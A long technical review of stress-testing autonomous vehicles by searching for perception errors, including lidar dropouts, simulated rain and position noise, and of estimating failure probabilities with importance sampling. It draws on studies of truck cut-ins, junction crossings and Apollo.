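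Suppose a car 20 metres ahead drops out of the planner's list of objects, and the vehicle behind it can brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. The car has to reappear before the required deceleration exceeds that limit:

| Closing speed | Time to collision | Required deceleration at 20 m | Longest safe absence | Frames, at 10 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 4.0 s | 0.6 m/s² | 3.6 s | 36 |
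| 10 m/s | 2.0 s | 2.5 m/s² | 1.3 s | 12 |
| 15 m/s | 1.3 s | 5.6 m/s² | 0.26 s | 2 |

These limits assume full braking from the moment the car reappears. The real limits are shorter because brakes take time to respond and a tracker usually needs several detections before it starts a new track. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the planner can still lose the car for a second or two without consequences. At 15 metres per second, three missing frames make a collision unavoidable unless the vehicle can swerve. Delecki and colleagues define failure as a lost track, so they would count both cases as failures.

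### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

If the software overestimates the distance to the car ahead, the vehicle brakes late. If it underestimates the distance, the vehicle brakes unnecessarily, which endangers the traffic behind it but not the car in front. A sideways error can make a car appear to be in the next lane, where the planner may ignore it.

Random position errors largely cancel out, as the random pixel changes did in the taxiway test. If each position measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the average of ten measurements is typically off by about 0.6 metres. The chance that all ten errors point left is 1 in 1,024. A search can choose errors that all point the same way, so it can cause collisions with errors that would be harmless if their directions were random.

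The direction of the error also matters for traffic lights. Tian and colleagues shifted the colour balance of Apollo's camera. When the image turned reddish, Apollo misclassified a green light as red and stopped at the junction, blocking other traffic. When the image turned yellowish, it misclassified a yellow light as green and drove through.

### Disturbing raw data or perceived positions

A tester can disturb the raw sensor data or the list of objects that the software derives from it. Disturbing the list takes much less computation because the simulator does not have to render images or trace laser beams. It also works with any combination of sensors and tests the planner separately from perception. However, the tester has to decide in advance what kinds of errors to include, and few would have thought of the reversed heading that Delecki and colleagues found by disturbing the point cloud.

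A perception error model uses statistics to generate errors. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of these models calculate errors only for objects that exist in the simulation, so they can delete or move a car but cannot add a false one. Other models learn from recorded data how errors develop over time, for example with a hidden Markov model, in which the current state affects the next one.

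How errors in successive frames depend on each other can matter more than the average error rate. Suppose two models each miss a car in 10 per cent of frames. In the first, every frame is independent, so the chance of missing the car in ten given consecutive frames is 1 in 10 billion. In the second, a miss has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another in the next frame, which raises the chance of ten consecutive misses to about 1 in 26. A planner that is safe under the first model may fail regularly under the second.

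Disturbing the raw sensor data avoids these assumptions about the detector's errors because the real detector produces the errors, but it requires a realistic model of the weather or the fault. If the test uses recorded data, it also cannot show whether the vehicle would have crashed. A test that disturbs perceived positions can produce a crash, but it cannot show whether any rain or fog would cause the errors that led to it.

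### A truck and a car that cuts in

The most detailed recent test of this kind, from July 2026, is by Warner and colleagues. They tested a commercial driving system for trucks in a simulated motorway scenario in which a car merges into the lane just ahead of the truck. At each time step, the solver added an error to the perceived position of the nearest vehicle, leaving the raw sensor data unchanged. A run counted as a failure if the truck hit that vehicle. Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks, supported the study and employs three of its nine authors.

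The errors followed a normal distribution centred on zero. Along the road, the standard deviation was 1 metre plus 2 per cent of the distance. Sideways, it was 0.2 metres plus 0.625 per cent of the sideways distance. For a car 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to one side, the standard deviation was therefore 2 metres along the road and 0.225 metres sideways.

Warner and colleagues treat these values as an upper limit that a safety specification might set. They did not measure them on a real sensor. They argue that a sensor within the limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This argument holds for the size of the errors but not for their duration, because a sensor with smaller errors that persist for several seconds could be more dangerous than one with larger errors that change at every step.

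The truck's commercial planner generates many long paths, selects among them using ranked rules, and optimises the result for safety and comfort. It also has separate safety overrides. For comparison, Warner and colleagues ran the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. Under random noise, the Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40.1 per cent of runs and the commercial planner in none, so a good planner can tolerate a lot of ordinary position noise.

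They then compared random sampling with adaptive stress testing, using soft actor-critic, and with diffusion-based failure sampling:

| | Random sampling | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Computing time | 26 h 14 min | 5 h 32 min | 3 h 53 min |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.023 | $0.518 |
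| Average log-likelihood | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Average squared impact speed | – | 165 | 115 |

Both guided methods had first trained on 1,000 runs, which took about 9 hours for adaptive stress testing and 13 hours for the diffusion model. Even with training included, each took less time than the random baseline. The costs cover only renting one cloud computer with a graphics card, at $1.20 an hour.

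Adaptive stress testing was more than 20 times as efficient at finding collisions as the diffusion model, but its collisions were less likely under the noise model and tended to follow the same pattern. They also happened at higher speeds. If the speeds are in metres per second, the squared values correspond to impacts at about 13 metres per second for adaptive stress testing and 11 for the diffusion model.

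### How the penalty changes the collisions

Raising *α*, the penalty for runs without a collision, from 500 to 10,000 made collisions about twice as frequent but lowered the average log-likelihood from −2,465 to −5,360. With a large penalty, any collision improves the solver's reward so much that keeping the errors small matters little. Warner and colleagues set *α* to 5,000 for the main experiments and used a smaller training batch, which had improved both the collision rate and the log-likelihood.

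The search could also fail almost completely at some learning rates. The solver caused collisions in 96 per cent of runs at rates of 0.0001 and 0.0003, but in only 3 per cent at 0.00005 and 0.001. A tester who tried only one of the two unsuccessful rates could easily have concluded that the truck was very robust.

When Warner and colleagues reused the trained policy with the cut-in point moved by 5 metres, all 100 runs at each of the two new distances ended in a collision, with slightly higher impact speeds than before. The change is small, since a truck at 90 kilometres per hour covers 5 metres in a fifth of a second. The researchers did not test the policy on a different manoeuvre.

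### Could the truck have stopped?

We learn little about the planner from a collision that no planner could have prevented. Warner and colleagues therefore calculated surrogate safety measures for the 300 diffusion runs. Nine runs ended in a collision, and another ten were near misses, in which the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds.

A collision was classified as unavoidable if preventing it required a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, the most the truck's brakes could deliver. Four of the nine collisions met this criterion. The other five were attributed to the planner, because the truck could still have stopped.

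On average, the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds when impact was still 2.24 seconds away, while the required deceleration passed its limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. Time to collision is therefore useful as an early warning, whereas a required deceleration above the limit indicates that it is too late to brake.

The split into four and five is uncertain because the required deceleration grows without limit as the gap shrinks to zero. At a closing speed of 11 metres per second, it exceeds 7 metres per second squared once the gap is below about 9 metres, so any collision with the back of a car at that speed should count as unavoidable by the time of impact. The five exceptions may have been very slow impacts or collisions with the side of the car, for which the gap along the road is a poor measure. Warner and colleagues give no formula that would settle this.

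The label "planner failure" may also be misleading. Even if the truck was physically able to stop, its planner was working with a false position for the car. Replaying the five runs with correct positions would show whether the planner brakes in time. The planner probably would, since it avoided every collision in the 2,000 runs with random noise.

### Three patterns of error

A list of position errors does not explain why the truck crashed. To find common patterns, Warner and colleagues applied principal component analysis to 300 failures from the adaptive stress testing policy. The method works as follows:

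1. Each failure becomes one row in a table, with a column for the error at each time step.
2. The analysis finds the pattern across time steps that accounts for most of the variation between rows. This is the first principal component. The second accounts for as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on.
3. Each failure is then approximately the average sequence plus a weighted sum of the first few components, so a handful of weights replaces the full list of errors.
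4. A clustering algorithm, K-means, sorts the components into groups. Reversing the calculation turns each group back into a typical sequence of errors.

Warner and colleagues found three clusters and call the resulting sequences "eigenfailures". Applying these sequences to the simulated truck caused collisions in every scenario tested. The components were largest just before the collision, so errors at that moment probably had the most influence.

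The sideways errors were very similar in all the failures. The errors along the road varied more, and their first three components explained only 40 per cent of the variation. Warner and colleagues infer that errors along the road have a greater effect on the outcome. This does not follow, because an error that looks the same in every failure may be necessary for a failure. They also report that a bias to the left was necessary for a collision, presumably because it made the car appear to be outside the truck's lane.

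The learned policy also added errors to the right before the collision. Warner and colleagues consider these errors unnecessary and attribute them to the solver's search for a higher log-likelihood and reward. But under a normal distribution centred on zero, the most likely error is no error, so the errors to the right lowered the score. The policy may not have finished learning.

Another possibility is that the rightward errors helped cause the collisions. In Julian and colleagues' taxiway test, pushing the aircraft to the right first allowed it to leave the taxiway on the left. Similarly, a car that appears to move from right to left might give the planner a false sideways velocity. Replaying the runs without the rightward errors would show which explanation is correct.

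### Missing cars, false cars and delays

Warner and colleagues moved the car's perceived position but never hid the car or delayed its detection. Nascimento and colleagues compared six types of error in 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights. They applied the errors only to the list of objects, not to raw sensor data. Five other cars had the right of way and approached at up to 54 kilometres per hour. A simple controller looked for a gap in this traffic and adjusted the crossing car's speed to arrive in the middle of the gap.

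In the 8,695 baseline runs, which already included some ordinary sensor noise, the car crashed about once in 100 runs. The added errors roughly tripled the odds of a collision overall and reduced the average smallest distance to another vehicle from 8.6 to 7.0 metres. The types of error differed considerably:

| Error | Odds of a collision, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| One car missing | 5.2 |
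| Blind region 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.9 |
| Positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 |
| One false car | 2.2 |
| Delay of 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.8 |
| All distances wrong by the same percentage | 1.5 (not significant) |

Missing objects were the most dangerous error, as expected with a controller that drives into apparent gaps. A false car also made collisions more likely, possibly because it led the controller to reject a safe gap and aim for a worse one. During the longer delay, a car at 54 kilometres per hour moves almost 9 metres, which is about the typical minimum distance in the baseline runs.

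The data on wrong distances are consistent with anything from a one-third reduction in the odds of a collision to almost a tripling, so they do not show that these errors are harmless. The error could be as large as 100 per cent of the true distance.

All these figures probably understate the danger of an error that is actually present. In half of the test conditions, a single random draw per run determined whether the program applied the error. The probability of applying it was between 1 and 50 per cent. On average, the program applied the error in only about 18 per cent of those runs, but Nascimento and colleagues counted all of them as runs with an error.

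In the other half, the program made a new decision every 14.5 milliseconds. Even at an error probability of 50 per cent, an error lasted only 29 milliseconds on average. The experiment therefore mostly covers very brief errors and errors that last for the whole run. It provides little evidence about errors of intermediate length, such as those that might occur when heavy spray from a passing lorry hides a car for half a second or two seconds.

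### The same noise at four approaches

The traffic situation can matter as much as the error. Wang and colleagues simulated a car that enters a four-way junction from the south while another car arrives from one of the four roads. They added noise to the other car's perceived position and velocity, not to raw sensor data. They used the same noise distribution in all four cases and set its level so that failures would be reasonably frequent. The car entering from the south followed the Intelligent Driver Model and could change its speed but not its path.

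| Other car arrives from | Random runs per collision | Collisions among diffusion samples |
|---|---|---|
| South, on the same road | 688,000 | 21.3% |
| West | 46,000 | 0.9% |
| East | 10,800 | 1.6% |
| North, from the opposite direction | 1,300 | 0.5% |

With identical noise, collisions were about 520 times as frequent when the other car came from the north as when it came from the south. The tested car also comes from the south, so another car from that side starts in the same direction at a similar speed. The gap between them changes slowly, and the tested car has time to correct a mistake. A car from the north may turn across the tested car's path.

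The diffusion model was most useful where failures were rarest. It increased the collision rate by a factor of almost 150,000 for cars from the south but only about 6 for cars from the north. But it missed many kinds of failure for cars from the west, where its samples covered only 43 per cent of the range that random sampling found. The cross-entropy method, an older technique that fits a normal distribution to the failures, covered 24 per cent of that range and found no collisions with cars from the south.

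### What a better planner can do

Failure samples can also help a vehicle avoid collisions. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) built a planner that accounts for possible perception errors while driving through the same junction. Again, the errors affected perceived positions and velocities rather than raw sensor data.

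At each decision, the planner generates 200 sequences of errors that might cause a collision and simulates the outcome of each. It keeps the 40 that come closest to a collision and records where the other car would be in each. It then chooses the accelerations that keep its own car as far as possible from the nearest of these positions. Close to the junction, where the generator no longer works, it reuses the last set of samples and picks the most cautious acceleration that fits the current measurement.

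The original diffusion model needed 1,000 steps per sample and took 25 seconds to generate 1,000 samples, which is too slow for driving. A second network, trained to imitate it in a single step, took 0.28 seconds.

With the same sensor noise, the new planner had 11 collisions in 130,000 runs and the Intelligent Driver Model had 29 in as many runs, a statistically significant difference. The planner therefore prevented more than half of the collisions without any improvement in perception. It was also slightly less likely to arrive late. But both cars failed to reach their destination within the time limit in about 86 per cent of runs, so the comparison mostly concerns cars that had not finished crossing the junction.

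### Weather and traffic in tests of Apollo

*DeepQTest* (Lu, Yue and colleagues, 2023) tested Apollo 5.0 on simulated streets in San Francisco. Its deep Q-learning solver chooses from 142 actions, such as making a pedestrian cross the road or adding a lorry. The simulator, rather than the solver, controls the weather. It reproduces rain, fog, cloud and road wetness from the city's historical records, so the weather changes at a realistic pace, whereas an earlier tool, DeepCollision, could switch from sunshine to fog in a single step.

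Lu and colleagues compared three rewards, based on the time to collision, the distance to obstacles and the jerkiness of the ride. The time-to-collision reward worked best overall. It is positive when the time to collision is below 7 seconds and grows as the time gets shorter; above 7 seconds, it is −1. With this reward, 80 per cent of runs ended in a collision, after an average of 10.6 seconds.

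It is unclear from the study whether Apollo's own perception was running. Lu and colleagues describe Apollo's perception models but do not specify which of its modules they used. They do use camera images and lidar data, but as inputs to the solver, which uses them to choose its next action. If the simulator gave Apollo the true positions of other road users, fog and rain could not have affected its perception.

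The *DeepQTest* results give no sign that heavy rain led to more collisions. The published counts for the four roads add up to 123 collisions in 160 runs on a day with heavy rain and 133 in 160 on a clear day. This would be expected if Apollo received true positions, but the added traffic could also have been enough to cause most of the collisions in any weather. Either way, *DeepQTest* mainly tests how Apollo responds to traffic, and it did not add disturbances to raw sensor data.

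Some of the collisions may also have been unavoidable. Lu and colleagues' rules for realism allow a pedestrian or a traffic cone to appear 8 metres from the car. At 12 metres per second, the car would have to decelerate at 9 metres per second squared to stop in that distance, even if it reacted instantly.

### When the other sensor compensates

Tian and colleagues disturbed raw data and had Apollo drive on it, so their test can show whether one sensor compensates for the other.

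As the results for tilted sensors suggested, the lidar compensates for camera faults much better than the camera compensates for lidar faults. Other slight camera faults, such as a small displacement or dust on the lens, also caused fewer than two safety violations in 100 scenarios. Camera faults that destroy the outlines of objects caused many more, with 34 for a broken lens and 28 for overexposure, typically when a nearby road user changed its movement. Every type of lidar fault caused at least 51 violations, and electromagnetic interference caused 87. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo uses the point cloud directly to locate and avoid obstacles, while the camera mostly helps to classify them.

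Ageing lasers caused 61 violations in 100 scenarios, fewer than most other lidar faults. Tian and colleagues suggest that Apollo may adapt to gradual deterioration by relying more on its other sensors. Their test does not support this, because they injected the fault into separate scenarios rather than letting it develop over months. A simpler explanation is that when some beams are lost, the remaining points are still in the right place.

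They also repeated some of the tests with a real vehicle running Apollo 6.0. They covered parts of the camera lens with paper or scattered confetti on it, tilted or moved the lidar, and shone a strong torch at both sensors. Cardboard boxes took the place of other road users. For each fault, they selected ten violations from the simulations and repeated the selection five times:

| Fault | Simulated violations that also occurred on the road |
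|---|---|
| Paper on the camera lens | 60% |
| Confetti on the camera lens | 62% |
| Displaced lidar | 80% |
| Tilted lidar | 82% |
| Strong light on both sensors | 92% |

The high rate for strong light fits the idea that one sensor can compensate for the other, since in this case neither can supply what the other has lost. But these percentages apply only to faults that caused many violations in simulation. Tian and colleagues did not test whether scenarios that were safe in the simulator were also safe on the road. Not every violation was a collision, and they did not grade violations by severity, so the results do not show how many faults would have led to a collision.

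## Are the failures it finds really likely?

A failure that engineers can reproduce on a road may still be too rare to matter. Adaptive stress testing (AST) is meant to avoid this by returning the failing sequence with the highest log-likelihood. But that sequence may look unlike almost all real failures, and the disturbance model may not accurately reflect which failures are common.

### One exact sequence and many similar ones

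In the earlier example, the car has 60 lidar points, each of which disappears with probability 0.1. The most likely single outcome is that no point disappears, which happens in about 0.18 per cent of sweeps. Losing six particular points and keeping the other 54 is about 531,000 times less likely. But there are about 50 million ways to choose six points out of 60, so exactly six points disappear in about 17 per cent of sweeps.

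In the single-car test by Delecki and colleagues, the best failure sequence left the first two lidar sweeps untouched. For a car with 60 points, the probability of losing none in two consecutive sweeps is about 3 in a million. Leaving out losses that the failure does not need helps with diagnosis, but real failures would include ordinary losses in every sweep.

The score can also rank two weaknesses in the wrong order. Suppose a detector misses the car if three particular points disappear, and also if any 12 or more of the 60 disappear. The first weakness scores higher because losing only those three points is about 390 million times as likely as losing any exact set of 12. But the three points all disappear in 1 sweep in 1,000, while 12 or more points disappear in about 1 in 70. The second weakness therefore causes about 15 times as many misses, but the search would not report it.

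Structural reliability engineers call the most likely failure the design point. According to *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026), the area around it often accounts for much of the total failure probability when there are few random inputs. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) explains that this no longer holds with many inputs. The general reason is that random draws from a distribution with many dimensions are unlikely to resemble its peak (*Bayesian inference*, 2024).

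The junction test in the diffusion study by Delecki and colleagues had 96 errors per sequence. The most likely sequence is 96 zeros. A typical random sequence has a density about 7 × 10²⁰ times lower, but nearly every draw is one of these sequences because there are so many of them.

### What a seed guarantees

If a solver picks seeds uniformly at random, the simulator's disturbances follow the disturbance model exactly, as Lee and colleagues point out. Such a solver can get an unusual disturbance only by drawing it, and would have to try about 3.5 million seeds on average to get a single error of at least five standard deviations to the left. A solver that outputs the error directly can choose five standard deviations on its first attempt, and only the log-likelihood term penalizes that choice.

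Choosing disturbances by seed keeps each step plausible, but the whole sequence can still be extremely unlikely. About 1 seed in 44 produces an error of at least two standard deviations to the left, so a solver can find one for each of 20 steps fairly quickly. Random sampling would produce 20 such errors in a row about once in 10³³ attempts.

When a seed controls a whole point cloud, the score also includes noise unrelated to the failure. Suppose a sweep has 30,000 points with independent, normally distributed range errors. The log-likelihood then has a standard deviation of about 122 across sweeps. Giving all 60 points on one car an error of two standard deviations would lower the log-likelihood by about 90. A solver could offset that improbable disturbance with slightly smaller errors on the other points.

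*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) directly adjusts the noise, the random numbers from which a diffusion model generates videos of driving or robot manipulation, so that the video shows an event such as a collision. The driving model uses about a million of these numbers. Adjusting them without restriction easily pushes them out of their ordinary range and makes the video implausible.

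A reward for high density would not solve this, because density is highest when every number is zero, which is also far from ordinary noise. Seo and colleagues instead keep the overall size of the noise close to its usual value and penalise correlations and regular patterns. Their method raised the share of serious outcomes detected from 54 to 94 per cent. An AST solver that outputs sensor errors directly could use similar checks, but it should not penalise every correlation, because real sensor errors are often correlated over time.

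### Errors that last

Suppose a lidar places a car two standard deviations too far to the left at each of 20 steps. If the errors are independent, each one multiplies the probability density by exp(−2) compared with no error, which gives exp(−40) for the sequence. If they all come from one constant offset, such as a sensor knocked out of position, the factor exp(−2) applies only once. The same errors are then about 3 × 10¹⁶ times as likely, relative to no error.

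Most errors probably lie between these extremes. In the table, each error is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus new random noise. The values are log densities relative to a run without errors, and the last column is for a short glitch in the middle of the run.

| Correlation between successive errors | 2 standard deviations for 20 steps | 4 standard deviations for 1 step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −40 | −8 |
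| 0.5 | −14.7 | −13.3 |
| 0.9 | −4.0 | −76 |
| 0.99 | −2.2 | −796 |

The ranking reverses at a correlation just above 0.5. A search that assumes independence would rank the glitch as more likely, but if the true correlation is 0.9, the lasting error is far more likely. The lasting error is probably also more dangerous, because a tracker can often bridge one bad frame.

Researchers who model perception errors have long recommended accounting for how those errors change over time. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) treats errors as a time series. *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) reviews models that predict each error from the previous one, including one trained on real drives on European motorways and trunk roads. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists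 bounded bias, measurement noise and random jumps as three common kinds of perception error.

Assuming independence is especially bad here because lasting errors are effective at causing failures. In the diffusion study, Delecki and colleagues added independent noise to the position and orientation readings of a simulated lunar lander, but the main failure patterns were constant offsets, which made the lander drift away from its pad. In the junction simulations by Nascimento and colleagues, permanent errors multiplied the odds of an accident by 3.86, a larger increase than intermittent errors caused. An AST reward that assumes independence gives such patterns very low scores.

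Assuming that a detector's misses are independent can produce probabilities that are far too small. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, describe a detector that finds an obstacle in 99 per cent of images and causes a crash if it misses the obstacle for one second. At 20 images a second, they calculate a crash probability of 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. The crash would be far more likely if one miss made the next more likely.

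A tester can allow for lasting errors by drawing an offset once at the start of a run, counting its log-likelihood once, and adding smaller independent noise at each step. This requires measurements of how large the sensor's errors are and how long they last.

### The rain and the noise within it

The rain rate raises a similar problem. In their lidar study, Delecki and colleagues do not say whether the search chose one of its three rates for the whole scene or could choose a new one for every sweep. If it could choose a new one each time, the rain could jump from 20 to 40 millimetres an hour and back between sweeps, which real rain cannot do.

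The paper also gives no probabilities for the three rain rates. The reward it describes includes the log-likelihood of the sampled disturbance, but no term for how often it rains that hard. The result is therefore the most likely noise given rain at one of those rates, which may differ from the most likely failure on the road.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tracker loses a car in 1 in 100 scenes with very heavy rain and 1 in 10,000 scenes with light rain. If very heavy rain falls during 0.01 per cent of driving time and light rain during 5 per cent, very heavy rain causes 1 failure per million scenes driven and light rain causes 5. A search that ignores how common each kind of rain is would still direct engineers to the very heavy rain.

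Scores are also difficult to compare between rain rates. Heavier rain contains more drops, so LISA, the rain simulator, makes more random draws. If the score includes a probability density for each drop's diameter, it depends on the unit of length. Changing from metres to millimetres lowers the natural logarithm of each density by 6.9, so whether additional drops raise or lower the score could depend on the unit. To avoid this, a tester could compare scores only within one rain rate and estimate the probability of failure separately for each rate.

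### Does the solver find the most likely sequence?

Even if the disturbance model is correct, the solver may not find the most likely failure. A large penalty for runs without a failure can obscure differences in likelihood, because a solver with limited training has to estimate total rewards. If the penalty is 10,000, the solver can easily overlook a difference of 50 in log-likelihood. In theory, the penalty does no harm, because once it makes every failure score better than no failure, only likelihood separates one failure from another.

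In the truck tests by Warner and colleagues, other settings besides the penalty also affected likelihood. With each of two such settings, 98 per cent of runs ended in a collision, but the average log-likelihood was −3,182 with a larger memory of past runs and −7,513 with a larger penalty for distance. Both sets of runs used the same truck, traffic and noise model. The most likely collision does not depend on how a tester configures the solver, so the search with the larger distance penalty clearly ended far from it.

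These were short training runs, but the fully trained solver did not find the most likely collisions either. Diffusion-based sampling, which does not try to maximise likelihood, found collisions with a much higher average log-likelihood. Warner and colleagues describe these collisions as about as likely as the noise in random runs. In the taxiway test, some searches also failed to return the most likely failure available to them.

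A learned policy can also settle on one kind of failure. In their diffusion study, Delecki and colleagues compared failures from AST with 1,000 failures from random sampling. They measured coverage, the share of the random failures that had a similar counterpart among the generated ones:

| Test | Coverage, AST | Coverage, diffusion-based sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 3% | 88% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 0.2% | 98% |

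An engineer who fixed everything that AST found in the lander would have seen almost none of the failures that random noise causes.

A method can cause failures more often yet cover less of the range of real failures. When Wang and colleagues simulated a car approaching a junction from the north, the cross-entropy method caused collisions in 1.3 per cent of runs and covered 48 per cent of that range. Their diffusion model caused collisions in 0.5 per cent of runs but covered 90 per cent of the range.

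### Can a cautious noise limit replace exact likelihoods?

Warner and colleagues can defend against several of these objections. Their noise model is only an upper limit, so its likelihoods need not match those of any real sensor. But the limit applies only to the size of errors, and a simple calculation shows why their duration matters too.

In a hypothetical example, one sensor has independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A second has a random offset, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, that stays the same for 20 steps. At any single step, the second sensor's typical error is half as large. But averaging 20 measurements reduces the first sensor's typical error to 0.22 metres and leaves the second's at 0.5 metres. Software that relies on averaging would therefore perform worse with the second sensor, even though that sensor meets the limit on error size. To prevent this,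 the specification would also have to limit how long errors last.

A normal distribution allows errors of any size, so it doesn't set a strict limit. If the solver causes a collision with an error of five standard deviations, the tester still has to ask how often such an error occurs. A strict rule could be that the position error never exceeds 2 metres, and never exceeds 1 metre for more than half a second. Any collision within that rule would be a valid counterexample, however unlikely, and the developer would have to improve the planner or tighten the rule. However, searching for such collisions would be falsification rather than AST.

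### From failure rate to failure probability

The trained AST solver made the truck crash in 94.6 per cent of runs. This percentage measures how well the solver causes collisions, not the failure probability, which is the chance of a collision in a run without guidance. None of 2,000 unguided runs ended in a collision, so that chance is probably below 0.15 per cent in that scenario.

For the lunar lander, Delecki and colleagues found that adaptive stress testing caused a failure in 91 per cent of runs, while random sampling gave a failure probability of 5.6 in 10 million. The random estimate took two billion simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core.

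Importance sampling can estimate small probabilities with far fewer runs. The tester draws disturbances from a proposal distribution *q*, under which failures are common, and then corrects for having done so. If *p* is the original disturbance model and *N* the number of runs, the estimate is

(1/*N*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all runs that fail.

A run's weight is the ratio *p*/*q*, which for a sequence is the product of the ratios at all the steps. A failure that the proposal makes 1,000 times as frequent therefore counts as one thousandth of a failure.

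For example, suppose a detector misses the car with 60 points whenever at least 20 of them disappear. With the original drop probability of 0.1, this happens in about 1 sweep in 1.3 million. If the tester raises the drop probability to 0.3, it happens in about 1 sweep in 3. A sweep that loses exactly 20 points then has a weight of

(0.1/0.3)²⁰ × (0.9/0.7)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0000067,

and sweeps that lose more points have even smaller weights. A few thousand sweeps are enough for a good estimate of the original probability.

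The estimate is correct on average if the proposal can produce every failure that the original model can. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* states this condition and shows that the ideal proposal would produce each failure in proportion to its original probability. A proposal that meets the condition can still be useless if it hardly ever produces the common failures.

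Innes and Ramamoorthy give a striking example. They simulated a car that follows another at 70 kilometres an hour and has to brake when the car ahead stops. A perception error model, trained on the results of a camera detector on real images, decided in each frame whether the software saw the car ahead. They compared random sampling with a simple proposal and with one that they trained in stages:

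| Method | Runs that failed | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Simple proposal | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Simple proposal, more runs | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Trained proposal | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The simple proposal caused more failures, but they were so improbable that its estimate was about 10³³ times lower. With 100 runs, its standard error was less than a fifth of the estimate, which would wrongly suggest a precise result. Using ten times as many runs raised the estimate by a factor of 18,000, which was a better warning that it was unreliable.

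The same problem arises with language models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that an estimate can collapse even when the proposal distribution makes the rare event more frequent.

The trained proposal's figure of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ may be many orders of magnitude too low. The error model accounts for the other car's type, position, rotation and visibility, but given these, it draws each frame independently. It also ignores the weather, as Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge. A patch of fog could hide the car for a second, making a run of missed detections much more likely than the model assumes.

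An AST policy is usually a poor proposal for importance sampling. If it always outputs the same disturbance in a given state, it can never produce most other failures. Soft actor-critic supplies a probability density for each disturbance, so a tester could calculate importance weights, but a policy that has settled on one pattern would miss most of the failure probability. The state-dependent method in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* starts with a proposal close to the disturbance model and trains it with a measure that heavily penalises missing any kind of failure. It gave more accurate estimates than random sampling and earlier importance-sampling methods on four test systems.

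Importance sampling becomes harder to use as the number of random inputs grows, because the variance of the estimate increases roughly exponentially. A proposal distribution for every point in a lidar sweep is therefore unrealistic. A tester could instead sample only a few important variables this way, such as the rain rate, a constant position offset and the duration of a missed detection.

Delecki and colleagues' random baseline could have provided some failure probabilities for simulated rain, but they reported only whether each scene had a failure, not how many runs failed. If 40 out of 2,000 runs of a scene failed, the failure probability for that scene in the simulated rain would be about 2 per cent, compared with roughly 0.05 per cent if only one run failed.

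## How closely do simulated disturbances match real weather and real sensors?

A failure probability of 2 per cent in simulated rain applies to a real road only if the simulated rain affects the sensor as real rain does. A tester can judge this by four standards:

- The altered point clouds or images have the same statistics as real ones, such as the share of missing points.
- A detector loses as much accuracy in simulated weather as in real weather.
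- The detector bases its output on the same parts of the data.
- The software fails in the same way and at the same moments.

A simulation can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose simulated rain removes the right number of lidar points but removes them evenly across a car, while real rain removes them mostly from dark paintwork. The point counts match, but the detector may make different errors. AST returns individual failure sequences, so it depends on the fourth standard, while most published comparisons concern the first two.

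### Points and return intensities

In *WeatherGen*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model to generate lidar scans in snow, fog and rain. They compared its output, and that of three physics models, with real scans from Seeing Through Fog, a dataset of drives in bad weather. They used 200 generated scans for each kind of weather. One measure, the Fréchet distance, passes both sets of scans through a neural network and compares the averages and spreads of the network's outputs. Another measure divides the scene, seen from above, into cells and compares how often each cell contains points. Both are 0 if the two sets match perfectly.

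| Weather | Fréchet distance, physics model | Fréchet distance, WeatherGen | Cell difference, physics model | Cell difference, WeatherGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 106 | 59 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Fog | 319 | 314 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Rain (LISA) | 301 | 86 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

The learned generator came much closer than the physics model to real snow and rain but, by the first measure, hardly closer to real fog. Its advantage comes largely from having trained on other scans from the same dataset. Before its final round of training on those scans, its Fréchet distance in heavy snow was 222, about twice that of the physics model.

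The physics models are also partly fitted. Hahner and colleagues chose the reflectivity constant in their fog model so that its intensities resembled those of real fog in this dataset. They also stretched the results to the lidar's full scale of 0 to 255, because the sensor adjusts its own gain in a way the manufacturer does not disclose. A tester using another lidar would have to recheck both choices.

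The largest discrepancy found so far is in return intensity, the strength of the reflected pulse. In *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles*, Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026) compared intensities from a simulated city with physics-based snow and rain against those in real recordings. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, was 10.5 for snow and 10.3 for rain. They then trained a network to produce more realistic intensities and reported divergences of 0.27 and 0.12.

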